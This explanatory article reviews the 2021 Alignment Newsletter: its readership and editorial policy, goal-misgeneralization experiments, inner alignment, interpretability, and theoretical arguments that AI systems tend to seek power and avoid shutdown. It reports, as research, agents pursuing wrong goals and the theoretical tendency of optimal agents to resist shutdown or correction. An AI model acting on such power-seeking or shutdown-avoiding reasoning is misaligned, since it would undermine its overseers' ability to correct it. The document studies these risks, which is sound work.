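# The Alignment Newsletter, April to June 2021: inner alignment, power-seeking and infra-Bayesianism

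## How the newsletter worked and what changed in spring 2021

The Alignment Newsletter was an email digest of research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. Rohin Shah created it in 2018 as a PhD student at Berkeley. According to EA Forum's *Alignment Newsletter*, he still ran it and wrote most of it in 2022, when he was a researcher at the AI company DeepMind. He read new papers and forum posts, explained them and, where he had something to add, gave his own view. The newsletter turned three in April 2021. Over the following weeks Shah published a retrospective, surveyed his readers and wrote down how he chose what to cover, then sent out nothing for four weeks.

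In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to obtain a numerical reward. The reward function is the rule that assigns this reward to situations or actions. A policy is the rule by which an agent (the system doing the acting) picks an action in each situation. Good reward functions are hard to write. In issue #155 of the Alignment Newsletter, Shah mentioned Hopper, a simulated robot that researchers use as a standard test of movement, where a policy that stands still collects a reward of 1,000. The same issue described a benchmark that Shah had helped build from tasks in the video game Minecraft, such as making a waterfall and taking a scenic picture of it. He and his co-authors chose tasks for which a reward function would be hard to write, and had people judge the results instead.

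Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system met in training and those it meets later. Issue #152, Shah's *How we’ve overestimated few-shot learning capabilities* (2021), includes a small example. Sam Devlin and colleagues had trained classifiers to distinguish human movement from artificial agents' movement in a navigation task. The classifiers agreed with human judges on that comparison. When the classifiers had to compare two different artificial agents, which the training had not covered, only one of the six beat chance, with 52.5%, and the worst scored 22.5%. Shah believed that the sample was only about 40, so the exact figures deserve little weight. The experiments in #153 also involved distribution shift, and there the agents stayed competent in new surroundings but pursued the wrong goal.

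### What an issue contained

Issue #152 shows the usual layout. It opens with the highlights, in this case a single paper, followed by work on technical alignment under headings such as "learning human intent" and "forecasting". Sections on AI governance, general progress in AI, and news come after that. The issue has twelve items, of which nine are research or commentary and three are notices of jobs or mentoring.

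Shah wrote the summaries of all nine research items. They range from several paragraphs, including experimental results, for the highlighted paper to four words ("Exactly what it says") for a list of research ideas on AI governance. Three items also have a separate paragraph headed "Rohin's opinion". According to a standing notice at the top, the views are Shah's own and not DeepMind's.

Robert Miles recorded an audio version, which ran 11 to 22 minutes an issue that spring. Shah also kept every summary in a public spreadsheet. In 2019 he suggested, only half joking, that readers think of the spreadsheet as the real product and the weekly email as a log of changes to it.

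### Readers and the April retrospective

The first issue, on 9 April 2018, went to Shah and one test recipient. A year later there were 889 subscribers, and Shah wrote a first retrospective on the effort the newsletter took and the good it did. Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI announced it in *Rohin Shah Publishes One Year Retrospective on the Alignment Newsletter* (2019). Shah was writing for technical safety researchers, but he estimated that the whole field, including policy people, could account for only 100 to 200 of the 889. To find out who the others were, he drew 25 subscribers at random. Six were researchers with no publicly obvious interest in existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future), and he could not easily find another five. The rest included students, people at AI startups and members of the existential-risk community.

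The second retrospective appeared on the forum LessWrong on 7 April 2021 (GreaterWrong, 2021). The newsletter now had 2,443 subscribers, though Shah had done nothing to publicise it. The share who opened a typical issue had fallen from just over 50% to about 39%, but opens per issue had risen from about 450 to about 950 because the list had grown. The falling rate did not worry Shah, who wrote that people's interests change and many readers stop opening an email without unsubscribing.

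The click rate on links, however, had dropped from between 10% and 15% to about 4%. That is about 98 of 2,443 people, compared with between 89 and 133 of 889 before. The number of readers per issue had more than doubled, but about as many as before, or slightly fewer, clicked through to the original papers.

Shah thought this was partly because his summaries had changed. He distinguished "advertisements", which give the problem and the results so that readers can decide whether to open the paper, from "explanations", which also give the key insights, unpack jargon and add examples so that readers don't need to open it. Over three years he had moved from advertisements towards explanations. At the extreme, he gave a whole issue to one subject, such as a long forecast of when transformative AI might arrive. Readers who have just had a paper explained have less reason to click on it, so the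 number of clicks could have stayed flat because the explanations worked. It could also have stayed flat because newer subscribers were less interested, and the figures are not enough to distinguish the two causes.

Because the summaries were longer, Shah wrote fewer of them. In 2019 he had worried that the field was producing more than he could cover. By 2021 it was producing even more, but he covered less of it per issue because he had become surer of what mattered. His views had seemed to change every couple of months in his first year and a half in AI safety, but they had since settled into a framework, and he now chose articles partly by how well they fitted it. He conceded that other researchers would choose quite a different set, particularly from the academic literature, and that the newsletter had become a worse source for anyone who wanted an overview of the field.

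The same shift explains why Shah was still doing most of the writing. A call for contributors had brought in six people, for a total of nine besides himself, and two more, Georg Arndt and Sawyer Bernath, handled publishing and organisation. By his account, the new contributors were easy to train, wrote good summaries and got the newsletter back to a weekly schedule. Most of them then gradually stopped contributing. Shah would have had to recruit periodically to replace them, and he chose not to because he now wanted to produce "a newsletter about my views". He would still take on anyone who committed in advance to about 20 summaries.

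Shah warned readers not to treat selection as a verdict on people's work. An article might be missing only because it did not fit his picture of alignment. He was also often wrong about importance, even on his own terms. If a paper had not impressed him, talking to its authors almost always raised his opinion of it. And he was choosing ideas that other researchers would gain from hearing about, not necessarily those that do the most good. Steady progress on a known problem, such as learning from human feedback, could matter a great deal and still not be worth announcing.

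### The survey and the editorial policy

Shah attached a short survey to the retrospective and received 66 responses, at least one of them a duplicate. Under 3% of subscribers responded, and judging by the names, people who worked in the field were much more likely to answer than the typical reader. Respondents rated each part of the newsletter "Useless", "Meh", "Fairly useful", "Keep doing this" or "This is amazing!", which Shah converted into scores from 1 to 5.

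| Part of the newsletter | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Newsletter overall | 4.47 |
| Regular summaries | 4.27 |
| Highlights | 4.02 |
| Opinions | 3.95 |
| Source of interesting things to read | 3.91 |
| Long summaries (a full issue on one topic) | 3.88 |

Respondents rated the newsletter as a whole higher than any of its parts. Shah suggested that people subscribe for different things, so everyone likes the whole but only some like any given part. When asked what they valued, respondents most often said that the newsletter kept them up to date on the field, especially on work that did not appear on the Alignment Forum, the main discussion site for alignment researchers.

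He was surprised that the long summaries came last, since readers had gone out of their way to praise them, and concluded that he would probably write fewer. When one reader objected, he replied that some subjects would still get a full issue, but that he might now write something shorter for a topic like infra-Bayesianism, a theory of decision-making under uncertainty. The scores are weak evidence for even this modest change, because the bottom three lie within 0.07 of each other and 3.88 is very nearly "Keep doing this".

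A couple of respondents had also asked Shah to spell out his editorial policy. He did so in #149, on 5 May, noting that he was describing his current habits and not committing to them. To count as "high quality", an article had to present something conceptually new that the newsletter had not yet covered, with decent evidence that it was true, useful or worth considering. So he would skip most replications, unless he had doubted the original result. He also looked for a plausible way the knowledge could help an alignment researcher.

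In the early days a few subfields, especially reward learning, had met that last test, and he had tried to cover most of the good work in them. By 2021 he found so many subfields exciting that he could not keep up, and he relied on quick judgements about which papers looked promising. He still tried to cover almost every good new paper or post that addressed alignment directly, and the gaps in his coverage were in related literature.

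Highlights had to meet a separate test of whether they would be useful for most technical alignment researchers to read. Shah said a paper full of practical tricks for learning from human feedback would fail this test. It could be excellent and have a large effect, but most technical researchers do not work with such systems and would not read it. He included the editorial policy itself among the highlights because he thought readers should know what they were getting.

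In a summary, Shah wrote only what the authors would agree with, and he often gave them a chance to comment first. In an opinion, he wrote what he believed himself, whether or not the authors agreed. If he thought a claim was wrong, he usually left it out of the summary unless it was central to the paper. When he kept such a claim, he typically said in the opinion that he disagreed, though he might not if he had made the point in an earlier issue or if explaining it would take too long. A paper with a faulty minor claim could therefore look sounder in the newsletter than in the original, and a summary without an opinion did not mean that Shah agreed with the paper.

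Two weeks later, in #151, Shah highlighted a paper on making neural networks easier to understand. He noted that he did not generally follow that literature and had picked the paper because he happened to see and like a blog post about it. Readers could normally take a highlight as at least his choice of the most useful work in its field, he wrote, but not this time. He was similarly open when he covered his own research, telling readers after summarising the Minecraft benchmark that they would not be surprised to hear he was excited about it.

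### Dates and the slowdown

In the retrospective, Shah described the newsletter as pretty stable and gave no hint that it would appear less often. He noticed that it had reached only #145 after three years, when a weekly newsletter should have reached about #157. He looked into it and found that he had published only every two weeks in the summer of 2019, which he had entirely forgotten.

Shah made the announcement six weeks later, in a note at the top of issue #151. He expected to be fairly busy over the next month and was aiming for an issue every two weeks, but added, "I don't know if even that will happen." The next issue appeared 28 days later, on 16 June, and the first comment below it on LessWrong began, "The newsletter is back!"

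Eleven issues, #144 to #154, fall between 1 April and 30 June. The titles in the table follow the index in Shah's *Alignment Newsletter* (2018). The dates are those of the audio edition, as listed in MyPodcastData's *Explore every episode of the podcast Alignment Newsletter Podcast*.

| Issue | Date, 2021 | Days since last issue | Title |
|---|---|---|---|
| #144 | 2 April | 9 | How language models can also be finetuned for non-language tasks |
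| #145 | 7 April | 5 | Our three year anniversary! |
| #146 | 14 April | 7 | Plausible stories of how we might fail to avert an existential catastrophe |
| #147 | 21 April | 7 | An overview of the interpretability landscape |
| #148 | 28 April | 7 | Analyzing generalization across more axes than just accuracy or loss |
| #149 | 5 May | 7 | The newsletter's editorial policy |
| #150 | 12 May | 7 | The subtypes of Cooperative AI research |
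| #151 | 19 May | 7 | How sparsity in the final layer makes a neural net debuggable |
| #152 | 16 June | 28 | How we've overestimated few-shot learning capabilities |
| #153 | 26 June | 10 | Experiments that demonstrate failures of objective robustness |
| #154 | 30 June | 4 | What economic growth theory has to say about transformative AI |

The forum dates match the audio dates for #148 to #152, but GreaterWrong lists #145 under 9 April, two days after the podcast. The issue on infra-Bayesianism, #143, came out on 24 March, just before the quarter began. According to GreaterWrong's archive, Joe Carlsmith's draft report on the risk from power-seeking AI appeared on LessWrong the same day as #148. Shah did not summarise it until #170, on 8 December.

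Shah published eleven issues in thirteen weeks, two fewer than a weekly schedule would have produced. The slowdown was brief, with #155 following on 8 July and gaps of six to nine days between issues until the end of August. The lasting decline began that autumn. There were 27 days between #168 and #169, and 46 days between #170 and #171, which came out on 23 January 2022. Shah then published nothing for more than five months.

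Shah returned on 5 July 2022 with #172, which contained only announcements and an apology. According to the episode notes of his *Alignment Newsletter Podcast*, he had been very busy and, "realistically", had also grown a bit tired of writing the newsletter. In 2019 he had always promised at least three more months, because he thought it bad for a project to proceed in fits and starts. Now he intended to resume but would not promise a weekly issue. #173, on new language models from DeepMind, followed sixteen days later and was the last issue; Shah's index and the podcast both end with it.

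## Inner alignment, interpretability and language models

Researchers often divide the alignment problem in two. Outer alignment means finding a training objective that rewards the intended behaviour. Inner alignment means getting the trained system to pursue that objective, including in situations it did not encounter in training. Inner alignment can fail even when the objective is right, because a reward function only scores behaviour in training, and several goals can earn the same score there. Alignment researchers had discussed this possibility at length since 2019, mostly without experiments. In June 2021 Shah highlighted experiments that produced the failure, and wrote that he was glad someone had finally run them.

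### Agents that learned the wrong goal

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained small neural networks to play simple video games from pixels. A program generated the levels, typically 100,000 of them, so that an agent could not rely on memorised moves. The team then changed one feature of the levels and observed the agent's behaviour. In the 2021 version, which Shah covered in #153, they called the result an objective robustness failure, meaning that a system stays competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. For the 2022 version they adopted the name "goal misgeneralization" from a paper Shah was writing with other colleagues, and later work also uses it.

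In the game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points, the only thing that scores. During training the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. A CoinRun agent that another team had trained and published behaved the same way.

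The agent still picks up many coins by accident, because they lie in its path. In *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), a standard agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. Even that small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. The evidence for a wrong goal is therefore that 200 million steps of training on a reward for coins barely raised the number the agent collected once the coins were placed randomly.

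When the team placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the failure became much rarer. One reader of their forum post put the drop at about two-thirds, and noticed that agents died or got stuck more often. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level could fetch coins anywhere in it.

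The maze experiments were less encouraging. An agent learned to reach a piece of cheese that always lay in the upper right corner, and went to the corner even after the cheese had moved. When the researchers varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner, the agent kept relying on location until that region was quite large. In a second maze, an agent that had learned to reach a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, and it chose the gem 89% of the time. The training levels gave no way to tell whether colour or shape mattered, so it is hard to call this choice a mistake.

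A third game rewards the agent only for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although it needed only half of the keys. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys shown in its inventory in the corner of the screen.

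These results show that the failure happens, but not how often it would happen outside toy games. Langosco and colleagues conceded that they had not proved it would occur "in problems of interest". They also inferred each goal from behaviour. In the 2022 version they made that inference precise by comparing two probabilities for a path τ through the game:

- p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R) is the probability of the path if something pursuing a reward function R produced it, averaged over the possible reward functions with weights η(R).
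- p_dev(τ) is the same kind of average over fixed rules of behaviour that pursue no goal.

Goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent earns little of the intended reward in new surroundings and p_agt(τ) is larger on average than p_dev(τ). The team calculated both quantities in a small grid world. For a realistic network, one natural definition of p(τ | R) requires too much computation.

It remains unclear whether the CoinRun agent detects the coin and ignores it, or never learned to detect it. The tools the team used in 2021 indicated that the right-hand wall mattered far more than the coin, but they could not rule out some response to the coin. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh and Nguyen (2024) let CoinRun agents ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. Help consistently improved performance, but when requests depended on the agent's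 internal state, they came only after the agent had made mistakes. Their follow-up suggested that the internal state does not represent the coin at all. If so, the agent lacks an ability as well as having the wrong goal, and the two kinds of failure are harder to separate than they appear in the CoinRun videos.

### Two readings of inner alignment

Koch and Langosco discussed this difficulty in a companion post, which Shah summarised in Alignment Newsletter #153. They found that alignment researchers used "inner alignment" in two ways.

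On the objective-focused reading, a sufficiently capable model will run some kind of search guided by an explicit internal objective, the mesa-objective. This may match the training objective on the training data but differ from it elsewhere. Developers would then have to specify an objective that rewards good behaviour in every situation the model will meet, and make sure the mesa-objective matches it.

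The generalization-focused reading makes no assumption about what is inside the model. The danger is that in unfamiliar situations the model stays competent and has large effects that people don't want. Developers would have to make the model behave well on the training distribution and then ensure that it never behaves catastrophically on any input.

The second reading requires much less of the training objective. Koch and Langosco thought this realistic, since how an objective would score behaviour outside training has no influence on the model that training produces. They also saw a problem with talking about a model's objective at all. Many objectives fit any limited sample of a model's behaviour. If researchers instead infer the objective from everything the model would ever do, every model pursues its own objective perfectly, and they would already know whether the model was safe. One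 reader objected that any failure in a new situation could count as a failure of the objective. Koch and Langosco placed such failures on a spectrum from plain incompetence to competent pursuit of the wrong thing.

The objective-focused reading remains useful if future models plan with internal goals and researchers learn to identify those goals. The game-playing experiments provide no evidence about either condition, and Koch and Langosco said they had not demonstrated a mesa-objective.

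Shah strongly preferred the second reading but warned that his preference was "not independent evidence", because the post's description of that reading came partly from his own talks, comments and conversations with the authors. He had also advised the team throughout the experiments but did not mention this when he highlighted them.

### Christiano's low-stakes assumption

Both readings are about distribution shift. In *Low-stakes alignment* (April 2021), which Shah summarised in #149, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano suggested setting it aside at first and solving the rest of the alignment problem. He called a situation low-stakes if no single decision or small group of decisions matters much, so that people care only about a system's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. When the inputs change, the system may do badly for a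 while, but the mistakes do little harm in total, so its developers can train it on the new cases as they appear and don't need to foresee every tricky one.

Christiano also gave a formal version. Suppose the system makes T decisions. Let ρ be the most any one decision can change the expected outcome if the system behaves well from then on, and let k be the delay, in decisions, before it learns from a given case. The system should fall short of what an aligned system would achieve by at most a constant multiple of ρk√T. With a hundred times as many decisions, the permitted loss grows only tenfold, so the average loss per decision shrinks.

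The argument that a good objective is enough starts from the total loss, which is the sum, over all decisions, of the gap in value between what an aligned system would have done and what the actual system did. Given the right values, ordinary training on incoming data reduces exactly this sum, and a known theorem bounds it by a multiple of √T when the training loss is convex (bowl-shaped). A neural network's loss isn't convex, so Christiano relied on judgement for that case. Training may miss the best model, but he expected this to hurt aligned and unaligned models alike.

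Shah liked the assumption because it concerns the world rather than the AI system. Another way to isolate the problem would be to assume the system tries to do what its objective rewards, but this assumes part of what researchers want to achieve.

Developers would still have to find the objective, and Christiano did not think that was easy. Nobody can compute the true value of each decision, since it may depend on facts that come to light years later. Developers would also need to find out what the model has learned and how it generalises from questions people can check to questions they can't. Even if safeguards meant that any large change took thousands of small steps, catastrophe could still happen if people understood none of the steps. A later commenter on the post declared the low-stakes problem mostly solved, but cited no experiment, and better average behaviour on tasks that people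 can check does not settle the questions Christiano left open.

### Interpretability and sparse final layers

Finding out what a model knows is a task for interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. Issue #147 covered a survey of the field by Peter Hase, Owen Shen and co-authors, who summarised 70 papers and linked to another 90. They judged that the field's concepts had become much clearer and its methods had made real progress. Researchers could sometimes identify what a neuron represents, find the training data behind a particular prediction, or work out how to change an input to get a different result. But the field had too many competing ways to evaluate a method, and it was often unclear which techniques to compare a new one with. Researchers publishing at computer vision, language and general machine learning conferences mostly did not cite work from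 the other two groups, so they kept reinventing the same things.

Shen asked Shah to add another area of progress to the summary, models that are easier to interpret by design and still fairly competitive. Four weeks later, Shah highlighted an example in #151. *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (Wong, Santurkar and Mądry, 2021) changed only the final layer of a network. The kind of image classifier it used first turns a picture into 2,048 numbers, called features. The final layer then adds these up with different weights for each class, and the class with the highest total is the answer. Each class has thousands of weights, which is too many for a person to follow the sum.

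Wong and colleagues kept the features and refitted the final layer. Their method, the elastic net, minimises the prediction error plus a penalty on the weights β:

λ [ (1 − α) ½ ‖β‖₂² + α ‖β‖₁ ]

‖β‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values, and penalising it pushes many weights to exactly zero. ‖β‖₂² is the sum of their squares, and α sets the balance between the two. A larger λ generally leaves fewer nonzero weights. The team fitted layers over a range of λ and chose the sparsest one whose accuracy was within 5% of the best. For ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, about 20 features per class can be enough. They then visualised each remaining feature using synthetic images that strongly activate it or, for text, word clouds of the words that strongly activate it.

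The table gives accuracy in per cent, first with the whole layer and then with only the most heavily weighted features (ten for images, five for text).

| Task | Dense layer | Sparse layer | Dense, top features only | Sparse, top features only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 74.03 | 72.24 | 58.46 | 69.78 |
| Places-10 scenes | 83.30 | 77.40 | 83.60 | 77.40 |
| Film review sentiment | 91.51 | 90.37 | 53.10 | 90.37 |
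| Toxic comments | 83.33 | 82.47 | 55.35 | 82.33 |
| Insulting comments | 72.72 | 77.14 | 50.00 | 75.80 |

The sparse layer is usually only slightly less accurate than the dense one, though the gap is nearly six points for scenes, and the sparse layer does better on insults. The last two columns matter more for interpretability. Inspecting only the main features of a dense layer usually reveals a small part of what determines the answer, while the main features of a sparse layer account for nearly all of it. Scenes are the exception, because ten features are enough there with either layer.

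To test whether people understood the result, the researchers showed them pictures of five features for a class without naming the class, then asked them which of three photographs the model would match most strongly with it. Participants were right 63% of the time with the sparse layer and 36% with the dense one, compared with 33% for guessing. Because they didn't know the class, they couldn't just name the object in a photograph and assume the model agreed.

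The sparse layer also exposed a fault in a language model. Developers had retrained a detector of toxic comments so that it would stop treating words for religions and other identities as signs of toxicity. The word clouds showed that it now treated these words as strong evidence that a comment was not toxic. Adding "christianity" to the end of a toxic comment made the sparse version label it non-toxic 74.4% of the time. The same addition worked on the original dense model 62.2% of the time. The second figure matters because the sparse layer is a replacement, and findings about it may not hold for the original network.

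In a final test, the team looked at images the model had misclassified because of a single feature. In 60% of cases, participants thought the feature behind the wrong answer fitted the image better than the feature for the right answer. When the team substituted a random feature, the figure was 11%.

Shah admired the design of these tests, which kept people's prior knowledge out of the results, but in Alignment Newsletter #151 he called the results "very much a first step". He would expect people who really understood the model to score above 95% on the three-photograph test. The method also leaves all the earlier layers unexplained, and Shah expected gains from studying those.

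In November 2025, researchers at OpenAI took sparsity much further, training small language models in which most weights throughout the network are zero. Neel Nanda, who runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, had once hoped the field would fully reverse-engineer AI models, but by 2025 he saw interpretability as one useful safety tool among many.

### Few-shot learning and Schulman's sceptic

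Two items in the June issues concerned language models. The first, *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (Perez, Kiela and Cho, 2021), examined how researchers measured few-shot learning, the ability to perform a task after reading a prompt with a few worked examples. GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, could do this. The paper pointed out that researchers often tried many prompts on a large set of further examples and reported the best one, so a prompt with five examples had been chosen using far more. An extreme case was CLIP, an image model admired for classifying ImageNet pictures without any examples. Its developers had tuned its prompts and label names on ImageNet's 1.28 million training images.

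Perez and colleagues measured what happens without this extra help. They tested nine models, the largest with 175 billion parameters, on 41 kinds of factual question, such as where a person was born. For each kind, they used only five examples to choose among about 12 candidate prompts. In one method, cross-validation, they put four examples in the prompt, tested the model on the fifth, and averaged over the possible splits. In the other, they gave the model the examples one at a time and scored each prediction.

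Prompts chosen by either method scored 5 to 7 percentage points below the best prompt. Selection recovered only 20% to 40% of the gap between an average prompt and the best. For most model sizes, the chosen prompt had only about a 56% chance of beating a random pick, and using up to 40 examples gave no clear improvement. Shah's estimate of the inflation in published results was a little lower, at 3 to 5 points, because he read the gap between random and best prompts off a chart and subtracted what selection recovers. The paper's own figure is the better one to use.

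The same problem appeared elsewhere. A leading few-shot method called ADAPET averaged 77.2 on a set of language tasks with the best settings, but 73.0 with settings chosen by cross-validation, below the 74.1 and 76.8 of two older methods it had supposedly overtaken. These models are now long out of date, but the point about counting every example used to design a system applies to any benchmark.

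The second item was a post by John Schulman, who had led the development of the training algorithm used in the CoinRun experiments. According to Shah's summary in #153, Schulman set out three arguments from a sceptic about alignment research and an advocate's reply to each. He leaned towards the advocate but thought the sceptic had good points.

The sceptic first argues that alignment gets easier as models get smarter, because a capable model learns the difference between human smiles and human well-being, and people need only prompt it to act as "a wise and benevolent AI advisor". The advocate replies that prompting is a poor form of finetuning (further training on a chosen task), so developers might as well finetune. In another paper in #152 that supports this, Brian Lester and colleagues used gradient descent, the usual method of training networks, to optimise a prompt's numerical representation.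 The optimised prompt clearly beat prompts written by hand and roughly matched full finetuning at about 10 billion parameters. The advocate adds that smarter models also find cleverer ways to exploit a faulty reward function, so greater ability makes alignment harder as well as easier.

The sceptic then doubts that alignment differs from ordinary product work, since a company could have trained models on human feedback just to make better products. The advocate grants the overlap but says that alignment research is rarely the quickest way to improve a product, so it needs teams who will pursue it anyway. Shah agreed and added that, in practice, people focused on products did not use human feedback. That soon changed, as OpenAI used human feedback to train ChatGPT, released in November 2022, and the method became standard in building commercial chatbots.

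Finally, the sceptic proposes waiting until superhuman models exist, arguing that nobody can usefully study how to align them before then. The advocate answers that companies will meanwhile deploy systems that maximise revenue or engagement, and that alignment work could improve these systems. Alignment may also need many conceptual advances, which have to be ready before people feel obliged to use very powerful systems. Many approaches did not require more capable models, so researchers could already work on them in 2021.

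## Power-seeking: Turner's theorem and Carlsmith's argument

An agent seeks power when it acts to gain or keep options, resources or control that would serve many different goals. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro, in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in 2012, argued that capable AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek power. A system with the goal of calculating digits of pi and one with the goal of making paperclips would both get further if they stayed switched on, had more computers and kept people from changing their goals. Bostrom called this pattern instrumental convergence. Instrumental convergence makes wrongly learned goals more worrying. A CoinRun agent with the wrong goal only runs past a coin, but a far more capable system with the wrong goal could have a reason to stop people from correcting it.

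In 2021, Shah covered two attempts to make this argument precise. He summarised a theorem by Alex Turner in #153 (June) and Joe Carlsmith's April draft report on the risk from power-seeking AI in #170 (December).

### Turner's theorem

Turner asked what an observer can predict about an agent if the observer knows that it acts optimally for some reward function, but not which one. He had already answered this for the case where each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution. The result Shah summarised in the Alignment Newsletter drops that assumption but requires the environment to have a certain symmetry.

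Shah's example is a choice between a small shop, which sells books and video games, and a supermarket, which sells food, plants, cleaning supplies and tools. An agent that mainly wants books should go to the shop. Swapping the shop with the supermarket, books with food, and video games with plants gives a new reward function that values food exactly as the old one valued books, so an agent with this reward function should go to the supermarket. Every reward function that favours the shop has a partner of this kind that favours the supermarket, so the first group can't outnumber the second. But the swap doesn't turn every reward function that favours the supermarket into one that favours the shop. An agent that wants only tools, for example, prefers the supermarket before and after the swap. Hence at least half of reward functions, counted this way, favour the place with more options. If the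 agent takes home a single item and values all six differently, the best item is in the supermarket in two-thirds of the possible orderings.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, restates the mathematics before criticising it. The world has a finite number of states, and rewards shrink by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, with each step into the future. Each policy that starts from a state s produces a list of how often the agent visits every state, with later visits counting for less. Multiplying each entry by that state's reward and adding up gives the policy's value. Let F(s) be the set of all the lists the agent could produce from s. If F(s) contains a copy of F(s′) once some pairs of states have swapped labels, then s offers at least as many options as s′. Turner and his co-authors, one of whom was Shah, define power as

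Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V\* is the value of the best policy from s, and E averages over the reward functions the observer thinks possible. Subtracting R(s), the reward for the current state, means the agent gets no credit for where it already is. The fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. The team proved that when F(s) contains a copy of F(s′), the permutations of the rewards that give s more power than s′ are at least as numerous as those that give s′ more power than s. They proved a similar result about which action is optimal when the actions lead to separate parts of the world.

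An action that leads to less power can still be more likely to be optimal. An appendix to *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) describes a small environment in which going north leads to a state with power 3/4 and going north-east leads to one with power 2/3, but going north-east is more likely to be optimal.

The extension to shutdown applies to agents that maximize their average reward over an unlimited future. In a finite world, such an agent eventually repeats some cycle of states forever, and only the average reward in that cycle matters. Shutdown is a cycle of one state, which leads only to itself. If there are 99 other states in which the agent could stay forever, and no cycles of more than one state, shutdown has the highest reward in only one of every hundred possible orderings. Optimal policies therefore tend to avoid shutdown, even though the agent isn't rewarded for survival.

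Shah gave two caveats. First, the swapped reward function may be very improbable. If the observer knows that the agent likes books and doesn't care much about food, a swapped function that rewards food is irrelevant. Assuming that simpler reward functions are more likely doesn't by itself make the swapped function very improbable, because a short program can search for the right swap and apply it, so the function that leads to power-seeking is only slightly more complicated than the original. Second, the result requires the symmetry, and researchers still disagreed about whether good models of real environments would have it.

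### From keeping options to taking power

Even where the theorem applies, showing that an AI system would take power from people requires a further argument. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow distinguishes the claim that something would be useful to have from the claim that it would be rational to pursue, which Bostrom had conflated. A billion dollars would be useful to most people, but few try to become billionaires, because the attempt would take too much time and probably fail. An AI system whose only goal is to fetch someone a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to gather resources on the way.

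Gallow then grants, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligent system's desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. Rational choice still biases the system towards leaving less to chance, keeping its present desires and having more choices later. These biases may be slight, since Gallow counts a system as biased towards an option if it picks that option from n alternatives with a probability above 1/n. The third bias resembles Turner's result, but Gallow denies that it amounts to seeking power in any ordinary sense.

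Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic. Tarsney treats power as the ability to bring about a wider range of outcomes, or of probabilities over outcomes, and proves that agents with random goals do tend to favour it. But many positions can't be ranked by power in a way that predicts which one an agent will choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one of them, which leaves the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, which leaves the others at 1/6 each. An agent that finds three outcomes perfect and one worthless does better in the first position, where it can rule out the worthless one. An agent that finds one outcome perfect and three worthless does better in the second, where its chance of the perfect outcome is 1/2 rather than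 1/3. Which position a random agent would probably prefer therefore depends on which kind of goal is more common.

This matters less when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. Tarsney expects most goals to make seeking such power attractive, unless the agent is already doing very well or the attempt has large downsides. The theory predicts much less in a world like today's, where many actors compete and even the strongest has no realistic chance of such control. So the force of the argument depends on how far ahead of everyone else an AI system might get, and theorems about goals can't determine that.

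Thorstad doubts that counting reward functions is a guide to behaviour. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has enough states, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there, which would give developers an easy way to make agents harmless. If a sophisticated agent would instead see that these states are all much the same, then counting states is not a good reason to expect it to avoid shutdown either. This is a strong objection to reading the shutdown result as a forecast, because it shows that the result depends heavily on how the modeller divides the world into states.

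Thorstad also develops Shah's first caveat. A person who would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her would have the opposite values under a swap, but this does not mean that person could easily have turned out that way. Upbringing shaped the person's values, as training will shape an AI system's. The reply is that training may shape them badly, as it did in the CoinRun experiments. The disagreement is then mostly about how well training works, not about symmetry. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that an agent that wants power may still not want it enough to destroy everyone else. States, for example, seek power but may also care somewhat about people in other states.

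### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, tried to avoid relying on models in which agents maximise a reward or utility function. He started from the idea that losing control of a capable agent differs from other accidents. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it doesn't resist the cleanup. A power-seeking system would resist people's efforts to contain it, and might be better at planning than they are.

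The argument concerns what Carlsmith calls APS systems, which have three properties:

- Advanced capability: they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion.
- Agentic planning: they make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- Strategic awareness: their model of the world is good enough to represent what would happen if they gained or kept power over people.

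AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, plans but has no strategic awareness, because its model covers only the Go board.

Carlsmith broke the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070. He gave each a probability assuming all the earlier ones are true, so the product of the six probabilities is the probability that all the premises are true.

| Premise | Probability, April 2021 | Running product |
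|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways once deployed than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
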